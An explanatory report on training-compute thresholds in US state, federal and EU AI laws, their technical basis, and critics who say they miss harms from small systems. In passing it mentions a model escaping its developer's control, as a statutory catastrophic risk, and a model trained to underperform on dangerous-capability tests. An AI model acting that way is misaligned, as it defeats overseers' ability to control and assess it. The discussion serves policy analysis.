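# Training-compute thresholds in AI regulation and the harms of smaller models

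## How training-compute thresholds work and which laws use them

A compute threshold is a rule that attaches legal duties to an AI model once the computation used to train it exceeds a set amount. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois each have one, and members of the US Congress have drafted federal versions. The duties mainly concern catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and fall on the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems.

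Much of the harm that people already suffer from AI involves systems far below the thresholds, such as a formula that scores benefit claimants or a program that matches faces for the police. Critics conclude that legislators have written into law the belief that scale is what makes AI dangerous. Defenders reply that computation is an easy first filter for the most capable models and that nobody meant it to cover every harm. A good part of this dispute depends on what the thresholds measure and what a company has to do once it passes one.

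### From parameters and tokens to a number

The models that these laws cover are very long lists of numbers, called parameters. A computer multiplies and adds the parameters together with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. Training sets the parameters. For a language model, the computer splits a passage of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), predicts each token from the ones before it, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

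Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second and measures a machine's speed. A data centre running continuously at 10^20 FLOPS would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Each step in the exponent multiplies the amount by ten, so 10^26 is ten times 10^25 and a thousand times 10^23.

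For language models of the usual design, engineers use a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

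Meta's Llama 3 70B has roughly 70 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's larger Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The smaller model is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while the larger one is at almost four times that threshold. Neither reaches the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The 405-billion-parameter model would have to be trained on about 41 trillion tokens to reach it.

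The formula is harder to apply in practice. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, so N should count only those parameters, and outsiders may not know how many there are. The alternative is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed and the hours they ran, but chips seldom run at top speed, so someone has to estimate the shortfall. It is also unclear whether to count computation outside the main training run. Developers may use another model to write training text, and they abandon some runs halfway. After the main run, they fine-tune the model on extra data and put it through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones.

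Lawmakers have partly defined which computation counts toward a threshold. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data. Neither includes inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer users' questions.

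### The laws and bills

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Report training plans, security of the model and test results to the government | President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and a training cost above $100 million; a separate trigger for fine-tuning | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
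| California SB 53 | 10^26; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | As SB 53, with faster incident reports and a filing with the state | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | As SB 53, with a yearly independent audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
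| Great American AI Act | 10^26 and revenue above $50 million | Federal transparency and safety duties | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10^26; two heavier tiers by revenue and AI spending | Framework, audits, licensed outside verifiers for the largest | Bill, since revised; not law |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption that the developer can contest | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | Duties apply since August 2025 |

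The threshold of 10^26 operations entered public policy through President Biden's executive order of October 2023. No model on the market had crossed it at the time, according to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. The order had two complementary definitions of a "dual-use foundation model", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. One was a written description based on a model's breadth and its potential to threaten security. The other was the numerical threshold, a stopgap until the Commerce Department could write something better. Above 10^26 operations, a company had to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the model's weights (the trained parameters, which are enough for anyone who copies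 them to run the model), and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the same duty applied above 10^23 operations because of concern about engineered pathogens.

Trump's rescission ended the reporting duty, but by then the same compute threshold was already in a California bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. The bill's text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It would have been much more demanding than any AI law an American state has enacted since. Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down completely and a written safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model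 could cause "critical harm", and the bill barred release if an unreasonable risk remained. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. The bill would also have placed obligations on compute providers and even auditors, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from a Washington think tank.

SB 1047 would have covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model would have become responsible for the resulting model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have set the compute thresholds, while the dollar amounts stayed in the statute, adjusted for inflation.

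Newsom signed a lighter successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The statute (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025) drops the cost test and defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". It includes integer operations because chips can also do some of this arithmetic in whole numbers, which a floating-point count would miss. A foundation model is one that learns from broad data, produces general output and adapts to many different tasks, so a highly specialised system could exceed 10^26 operations and still fall outside the law.

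SB 53 requires anyone who trains a frontier model to publish a short report at release, with the model's intended uses, the restrictions on its use and a way to contact the developer. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The more demanding duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they test for and address catastrophic capabilities, protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of using their own models internally. The law does not authorize the state to block a release.

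By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, including the compute threshold. The legislature would have to enact any change.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is almost the same. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original version had a $100 million floor on compute cost and also covered models made by distillation, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the amendments removed both provisions. Removing the distillation clause matters for small models because it was the only part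 of an American threshold law that covered models that had needed little computation of their own.

The amendments also replaced the compute test for large developers with a $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Under the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the act still has some distinctive provisions. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and share the cost of running it. Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

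Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, whose definitions closely match those in the California and New York laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as sharing one regulatory template. The main addition in Illinois is a mandatory yearly audit by an independent third party for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. This requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in the other two states.

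In Congress, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, adopted the 10^26 figure. Unlike the state laws, it counts a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeds $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. On 23 July, Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Democratic cosponsors including Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

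The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers by revenue and by spending on AI over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, and a licensed outside verifier would have to assess it. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation. The text gives no power to lower them, even if efficient training methods made dangerous capabilities cheaper to develop.

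A developer must pass the compute threshold to be covered by these laws, but most of its duties then depend on its revenue. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but no product on sale, would escape the heavier duties in all three states. It would also escape them under the July FRONTIER Act, a bill that applies them only to developers with both high revenue and high spending.

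By 4 December 2026 there were three serious federal proposals, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which lacks Obernolte's formal support, is the least prescriptive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside companies. It would also let a Commerce Department body limit the growth of capabilities or of "inputs to the development of frontier models". That could mean capping training compute, an obvious candidate for such an input, whereas the state laws use compute only to decide who must file paperwork.

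### The European line

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower and gives it a weaker legal effect. The Act imposes some basic duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, on developers of all general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. It imposes further duties for models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, these are models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models at the time. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones despite the compute used to train it.

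The Commission can also put a model in the class on its own initiative, even below 10^25. Annex XIII to the Act lists the criteria for that decision, which include training compute, the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the kinds of input and output, results on capability tests, and the number of users. A model that reaches 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. The three American states have no equivalent power over small models that turn out to be unusually capable or very widely used.

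In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how it interprets these provisions. They added a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as an indication that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate text, speech, images or video. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

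Developers of models in the systemic-risk class must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep their models secure and test them, including with adversarial tests. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act's timetable let the Commission enforce them with fines from August 2026. The Commission may also amend the 10^25 threshold without new legislation as algorithms and hardware improve. People disagree about whether 10^25 or 10^26 is the better threshold in 2026.

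### The harms that the duties concern

A company that passes a threshold must look for particular dangers, which the American statutes define narrowly. In California and New York, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escape the control of its developer or user. Risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form do not count, and a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. Illinois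 closely follows the same template.

The federal texts are slightly broader. The Great American AI Act draft omits the words "single incident", according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so losses spread over many events could be counted together. The July FRONTIER Act keeps those words but adds cyber weapons to the list. SB 1047 had set its financial threshold at $500 million.

The state definition would not cover an ordinary fraud in which a gang uses a model to clone voices and takes $1,000 from each of 10,000 people. The definition lists theft by false pretences, but the $10 million loss is too small, it comes from thousands of separate incidents rather than one, and people directed the scheme. A hiring program that wrongly turns away a million applicants does not even cause a kind of harm the definition covers, since nobody dies and no property is lost.

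The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly, including negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, which could in principle cover large-scale discrimination. The voluntary 2025 code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, concentrates on four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. The Center for Data Innovation describes this as a narrowing and adds that frontier AI laws are not specifically designed to protect privacy or civil rights.

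Small, discriminatory systems fall outside these laws because of both the compute threshold and the kinds of harm the laws cover. If California cut its threshold from 10^26 to 10^20, many more developers would have to publish reports, but none would have to examine whether their models treat job applicants or tenants fairly. SB 53 doesn't require that examination even for the largest models. California's legislators wrote in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may need further legislation, but that concern doesn't extend to discrimination or surveillance.

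The people who argue over these laws fall roughly into two partly overlapping groups. The first is made up of researchers and advocates, many from civil rights and the study of algorithmic bias, who are concerned about discrimination and surveillance already happening through AI systems. The second is concerned about severe harm from the most advanced models, including models not yet built. Compute thresholds come mostly from this second group.

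## Why regulators chose compute as a first filter

Legislators wanted a quick way to pick out the few models worth testing, ideally before training began. The dangers that motivated these laws lie largely in future models, which nobody can test yet. Testing every new model once it is finished would also be difficult, because developers release a great many and a serious test takes experts, time and money.

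Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, uses "anticipated" risks to mean harms from abilities that models lack but may soon develop. Newsom had asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. Anticipated risks have not yet caused any harm to measure, so the article proposed a threshold just above the training compute of GPT-4, then among the most capable models. Companies would test whether every model above it could help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or self-replication, and regulators would raise the threshold if the tests found nothing dangerous.

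*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defend the use of compute at greater length. Both start from the premise that more training compute generally produces a more capable model, and that a more capable model can do more damage. They then list compute's practical advantages over other measures, which explain its appeal to regulators at least as well as the premise does.

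### The practical advantages

Training compute is a single number, so a company and its lawyers can tell whether a law applies. Scores on capability tests go out of date as models improve, and the quality of training data varies in too many ways to rank. However, Pistillo and colleagues concede that the industry has no standard for measuring or reporting compute. Heim and Koessler think this matters little, because the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year, which far outweighs small differences in method. They would count only the main training run, since later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total.

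That advice was soon out of date. Heim also worked on a 2025 study with the same main title, by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the EU's Joint Research Centre. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends counting all computation that directly changes the parameters of the released model, with listed exceptions. It notes that its advice would probably have been different a year earlier, before several companies released models specialised in reasoning. Compute is an objective measure once a law has settled what to include, but experts are still changing their minds about what that should be.

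A developer also knows approximately how much compute it will use before training starts, because it has to work out how long to book tens of thousands of chips. The EU relies on this by requiring developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of knowing that it will. Early notice lets a regulator ask for the weights to be protected during training, when a thief could already copy them. Capability test results arrive too late for this, and user counts are available even later.

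Outsiders can check the figure, at least in principle. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, and they can add up the hours without seeing the model's design or its training data. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. If a developer rented 10,000 of them for 90 days, they could perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations at top speed, well over the EU threshold. If they averaged 40% of top speed, the total would be 9.7 × 10^24, just under it. A regulator can use the bill to work out the maximum possible compute and to justify asking questions, but can't tell from it whether a developer close to the threshold crossed it.

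*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the existing threshold regimes rely on figures reported by developers themselves. Biden's executive order provided a partial cross-check by separately requiring reports of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, but that requirement ended when Trump rescinded the order. When a company trains in its own data centre, there is no cloud provider with a second set of records. Erben and colleagues look at other checks, including protecting whistleblowers, monitoring large clusters, and comparing an estimate of training compute based on the hardware with one based on the model's size and data.

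Transformer considers secret training very unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. This argument is persuasive for a model far above the threshold, but less so for one at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, whose developer could get below the threshold with a favourable assumption about chip speed or a narrow reading of what counts. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that companies may find "creative ways" to do the accounting.

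Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score because a developer could train a model to do badly on a known test of dangerous abilities without removing those abilities, whereas cutting training compute, with the same methods, produces a weaker model. Heim and Koessler recognise that better methods let later developers reach the same capability with less compute, but they call this natural progress, not evasion. That distinction matters for catching developers who cheat, but a regulator looking for dangerous models has the same problem whenever one falls below the threshold, whatever its developer intended. Improvements after the main training run add to the problem. Pistillo and colleagues cite methods that raise capability as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Both papers suggest setting the threshold lower as a safety margin.

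The last advantage is political as much as technical. Compute costs money, so a compute threshold works roughly as a spending threshold and exempts small developers. In 2024, no small company or university laboratory would have crossed the European threshold by accident. Heim and Koessler put the cost at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a low rental rate of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip and leaving out staff and failed experiments. Actual costs were higher. Google's Gemini Ultra took roughly 5 × 10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs. At the same rate that would cost $35 million, but Pistillo and colleagues report estimates of $70 million to $290 million for its development.

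This protection weakens as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite research that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. If that continues, their $70 million training run would cost about $17.5 million by late 2028. American legislators have not trusted compute alone to provide this protection, so their bills and laws add tests of cost or revenue.

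### Testing after the threshold

Defenders of compute thresholds regard crossing one as only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. The developer must then notify the government and test the model, and any further requirements depend on the test results. Heim and Koessler derive this approach from the general rule that cruder measures should trigger lighter and more reversible duties. Strong security during training, for instance, is a reasonable precaution to require on the basis of compute alone, but the developer should be able to relax it if the tests find nothing worrying.

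Regulators in other fields also use simple thresholds to decide what to examine closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the site in depth. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their risks to society once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU, though that number is not meant to mark the point at which a platform becomes harmful.

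The EU's AI Act fits this description fairly well, since its threshold creates only a presumption and the authorities now have real powers at the second stage. The Commission can request access to a model to evaluate it, require the developer to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. Its AI Office prefers to start with what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. In California, large developers carry out most of the second stage themselves, choosing their own tests and judging the results. This makes it harder to defend compute as a harmless first step there, because a company that crosses the threshold may have to give the public only its own assessment of its model.

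Transformer argues that testing every model, without first filtering by compute, would require thousands of evaluations of models that almost certainly pose no catastrophic risk. Many startups could not afford this, though large companies could. Pistillo and colleagues add that the tests have no agreed standard and that it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than to prove that it lacks one.

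An invented example shows what a regulator gains and loses by moving the threshold. Suppose developers release 300 general-purpose models in a year, and 12 of them could help someone cause a catastrophe, but nobody knows in advance which 12. Ten models used more than 10^26 operations in training, and five of those are dangerous. Another 30 used between 10^25 and 10^26, and four of those are dangerous. Sixty used between 10^24 and 10^25, and two of those are dangerous. The remaining 200 used less, and one of those is dangerous.

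| Threshold | Models tested | Dangerous models found | Harmless models tested | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 10^25 | 40 | 9 | 31 | 3 |
| 10^24 | 100 | 11 | 89 | 1 |
| None | 300 | 12 | 288 | 0 |

If each test costs $500,000, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 costs an extra $15 million and finds four additional dangerous models, or $3.75 million for each. Lowering it again to 10^24 costs another $30 million and finds two more, at $15 million each. Removing the threshold costs another $100 million and finds the last one. That could still be worth paying if the model would otherwise help to start an epidemic. The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed model would do and who has to pay for the tests, and measuring compute can't determine either.

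The example's most important assumption is that dangerous models become rarer as compute falls. If the 12 dangerous models were spread evenly, 4% of the models at every size would be dangerous. A regulator using a threshold of 10^26 would then find fewer than one of them in an average year, and would do as well by choosing ten models at random.

Heim and Koessler write that a compute threshold can be set above, level with, or below the most advanced existing models. In 2024 they placed Biden's 10^26 in the first category and the EU's 10^25 in the second. Neither number has changed, but newer models use more training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Legislators copied the 10^26 figure from Biden's order, which was aimed at future models, and it now applies to products already on sale.

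### What the defenders concede

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They say it correlates with a model's prediction error, which correlates with the model's capabilities, which correlate with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals or network defenders cope with an attack. Pistillo and colleagues accept that specialised biology and chemistry models may be dangerous at low compute, and that small general-purpose models may become so. In 2025, Erben and colleagues reported that the link between the main training run and capability had weakened, partly because newer models do more of their computation while answering.

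Defenders of compute thresholds largely agree with their critics about discrimination. Transformer says the thresholds are poorly suited to addressing racial bias and the spread of non-consensual sexual imagery. Heim and Koessler want rules on bias in hiring, education and public services to depend mainly on how an organisation uses a system. They would apply copyright and privacy duties to general-purpose models of every size, and they conclude that most requirements in a full set of AI laws should not depend on training compute.

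They suggest one connection between compute and bias. More capable models attract more users, so a biased one affects more people. In a footnote they add that capable models may also fail less often, and that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger. The connection does not hold for many of the systems that worry civil rights advocates. When an agency adopts a formula to score benefit claims, the formula affects every claimant, however limited its capabilities.

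Given these concessions, the case for compute thresholds depends on other rules. Heim and Koessler can point to the rules on prohibited and high-risk uses in the same EU Act. The American frontier laws contain no such rules, so a person harmed by a small system in those states has to look to another statute.

### How many developers the thresholds catch

Transformer expected the burden to fall on "a handful of the largest AI developers" if the threshold rose slowly. That was plainly right in July 2024. Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported above 10^26. One company, Inflection, had reported a model above 10^25, and outside estimates put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and perhaps a few others above that level too.

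Epoch AI has since published a list of 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025. It names another 22 that are probably below the line but might not be. The uncertainty is large because many developers disclose so little that Epoch has to infer compute from test scores, which gives estimates that are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Several of the 33 are listed at 1.0 or 1.1 × 10^25, so correcting a modest error could remove them.

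The 33 models come from twelve developers. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five, and the rest belong to Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, Nvidia, ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only two models, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch labels the Claude estimate speculative. So in mid-2025 the claim that few developers are affected held comfortably for the American threshold and reasonably well for the European one.

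Using compute as a first filter becomes harder to sustain if the thresholds stay where they are. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected how many models would have crossed each threshold by the end of each year. Their central forecasts, with ranges for 2028 in brackets, were as follows.

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | about 30 | 77 | 165 (103–306) |
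| 10^26 | about 2 | 24 | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives similar figures for 10^26, with about 30 models by the start of 2027 (10 in the low scenario and 80 in the high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts start from Epoch's database of notable models, so they don't independently confirm each other. The database leaves out many lesser-known systems, and Epoch counts each large training run once, however many versions a company builds from it. A regulator who treated every version as a new model would have more models to deal with.

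Pistillo and colleagues report that only two models had passed a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, in 2017, and that more than 200 had passed it by the time they wrote. By May 2025, Epoch AI put the number at 324 or more.

The number of companies may grow more slowly than the number of models. Epoch's list averages just under three models per developer, and at that rate 165 models would come from about 60 developers. The number could be well below that, since the largest companies keep adding models. But even 30 developers would be more than a handful, and some would be far smaller than OpenAI or Google. In the American states, the revenue test would still exempt those smaller developers from the heavier duties, but the EU has no such exemption from its systemic-risk duties.

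One remedy is to tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that such a threshold would consistently catch 14 to 16 new models a year. Similarly, Erben and colleagues now recommend using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models and no longer trying to track a fixed level of capability.

The European Commission says its 10^25 threshold is under review, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. On Kumar and Manning's central forecast, that would cut the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. The other 53 would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, while better training methods are making models of that size more capable. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that cheaper chips bring more companies over the threshold without making any given model safer, so a regulator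 who raises it for that reason accepts more risk in return for less paperwork.

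## The objection that thresholds treat scale as the source of danger

Anyone who uses compute as a first filter has to assume that most of the dangerous models will be among the ones it catches. Critics dispute that assumption, and many go further and accuse legislators of misunderstanding how AI hurts people. The reasoning they attack has three steps:

1. Training a model with more compute makes it more capable.
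2. A more capable model poses more risk.
3. Oversight should therefore follow training compute.

Defenders such as Heim and Koessler treat the links between compute, capability and risk as loose tendencies, which may be enough to justify using compute as a filter. A law also needs a reason for setting its threshold at a particular number.

The alternative that critics favor depends on which link they reject. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) disputes only the link between compute and capability. It treats frontier AI as a new challenge to global security, but objects that nearly every major regulation rests on the assumption that developers improve their models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the long initial run on raw data. A critic with this view can still want strict rules for the most capable models, along with a better way to identify them. A critic who rejects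 the link between capability and risk has much less reason to single those models out.

### Hooker's case against the numbers

The most detailed version of the objection is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024). At the time, Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, which builds and sells language models. She calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She accepts that larger models brought a decade of progress, but argues that the performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute keeps changing, so a fixed threshold soon stops covering the models legislators intended it to cover.

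Much of Hooker's evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. In about two years, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77%. Some small models now outscore far larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Hooker credits cleaner training data, better designs and techniques that developers apply after the main training run. Some improvements add nothing to training compute. For example, a user may make a model more dangerous by pasting a very long file of sensitive biological data into its prompt.

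These comparisons count parameters, but training compute also depends on the number of tokens. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion. The usual rule of thumb gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. The smaller model has less than a twentieth of the parameters but used about a fifth of the compute. Both totals are well below 10^25 FLOP, so the example shows a newer model overtaking an older one, not a small model leading the field. Transformer grants that smaller models sometimes win but replies that frontier language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute".

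Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Scaling laws, which are fitted curves relating compute to a model's error in predicting the next token, predict that error fairly well. But legislators want to know things like when a model will be able to help with a biological weapon, and performance on particular tasks often improves in jumps or not at all. Code generation has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have been erratic. The curves are also often fitted to fewer than 100 models, and legislators need predictions far beyond the range of the data, where small errors grow.

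Hooker contrasts training compute with birth weight, which doctors use to identify infants who need extra care. A fixed cutoff works for birth weight because its distribution hardly changes from year to year. The distribution of training compute is very uneven and changes quickly. A threshold set too low gives regulators too many models to examine, and one set too high becomes what she calls "decorative".

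This argument is strongest against a law that treats its compute threshold as the point where danger begins. A regulator who uses the threshold only as a filter needs just a rough idea of how quickly danger declines as compute decreases, but Hooker's evidence suggests that nobody can estimate even that with much confidence.

Hooker writes that none of the policies justified the choice of 10^25 or 10^26, which is slightly too strong for the EU. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper that summarises her essay, quotes the European Commission's explanation that the capabilities of models above the threshold "are not yet well enough understood". The Commission set the threshold near the most advanced models of the time because it was uncertain about them. That uncertainty is a reason to examine those models, but it doesn't show that risk rises at 10^25.

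Hooker cited the biology threshold in Biden's executive order as one that had already failed. The protein model xTrimoPGLM had exceeded the threshold of 10^23 operations by a factor of six without posing a clearly different risk from earlier models. Developers could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training mix, since it covered only models trained "primarily" on such data. A single general threshold also weighs more heavily on developers of multilingual models, because each additional language requires more compute. Cohere For AI, which made Aya 23, is one of those developers.

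In July 2024 no deployed model met the American threshold, and only a handful would have met the European one. Hooker concluded that the rules were a precaution against harms that legislators expected from future models, while models already in use were producing bias, disinformation and toxic text. She accepted that scale adds to some risks, and cited evidence that larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more private details, which they can then leak. But she found these effects in models far below either threshold. She asked governments to say which future dangers justified the rules, so that the public could judge how officials were using scarce staff.

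The factual part of that point stopped being true with Grok-3 in February 2025, but a company can still comply with SB 53 without checking for any of the everyday harms Hooker lists.

### Critics who start from use

Even a perfect measure of capability would leave out much of what makes a system harmful. Hooker points out that two models can have the same training compute even though only one developer has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests. The harm also depends on the product around the model and on the people who use it. Cohere compares a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage, when the same wattage could power a refrigerator or run through a dangling live wire.

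In *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (2025), Dinah van der Geest, a senior digital programme officer at the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, rejects the links between compute and capability and between capability and risk. Her evidence against the first link is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that performed about as well as much larger models while using significantly less compute. Her main concern is the link between capability and risk. She imagines a government office that uses a small language model to screen asylum applications. A biased answer could deny someone protection or keep a family apart, and a more capable model would not necessarily be more dangerous in that job. She also cites a real case in the Netherlands, where a simple risk-scoring algorithm led the tax agency to pursue innocent families for benefit fraud.

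Van der Geest argues that risk comes from a system's data, its design, where an institution uses it, and the inequalities already present in society. She writes that thresholds are "closely tied" to "doomer" and long-termist narratives, by which she means a concern with human extinction and the far future at the expense of people suffering harm today. She is largely right about where the idea came from, since most of its advocates worry about catastrophic risks. But we can't judge from a rule's origin whether it works, and she also mentions another motive for thresholds, separating large technology companies from small developers.

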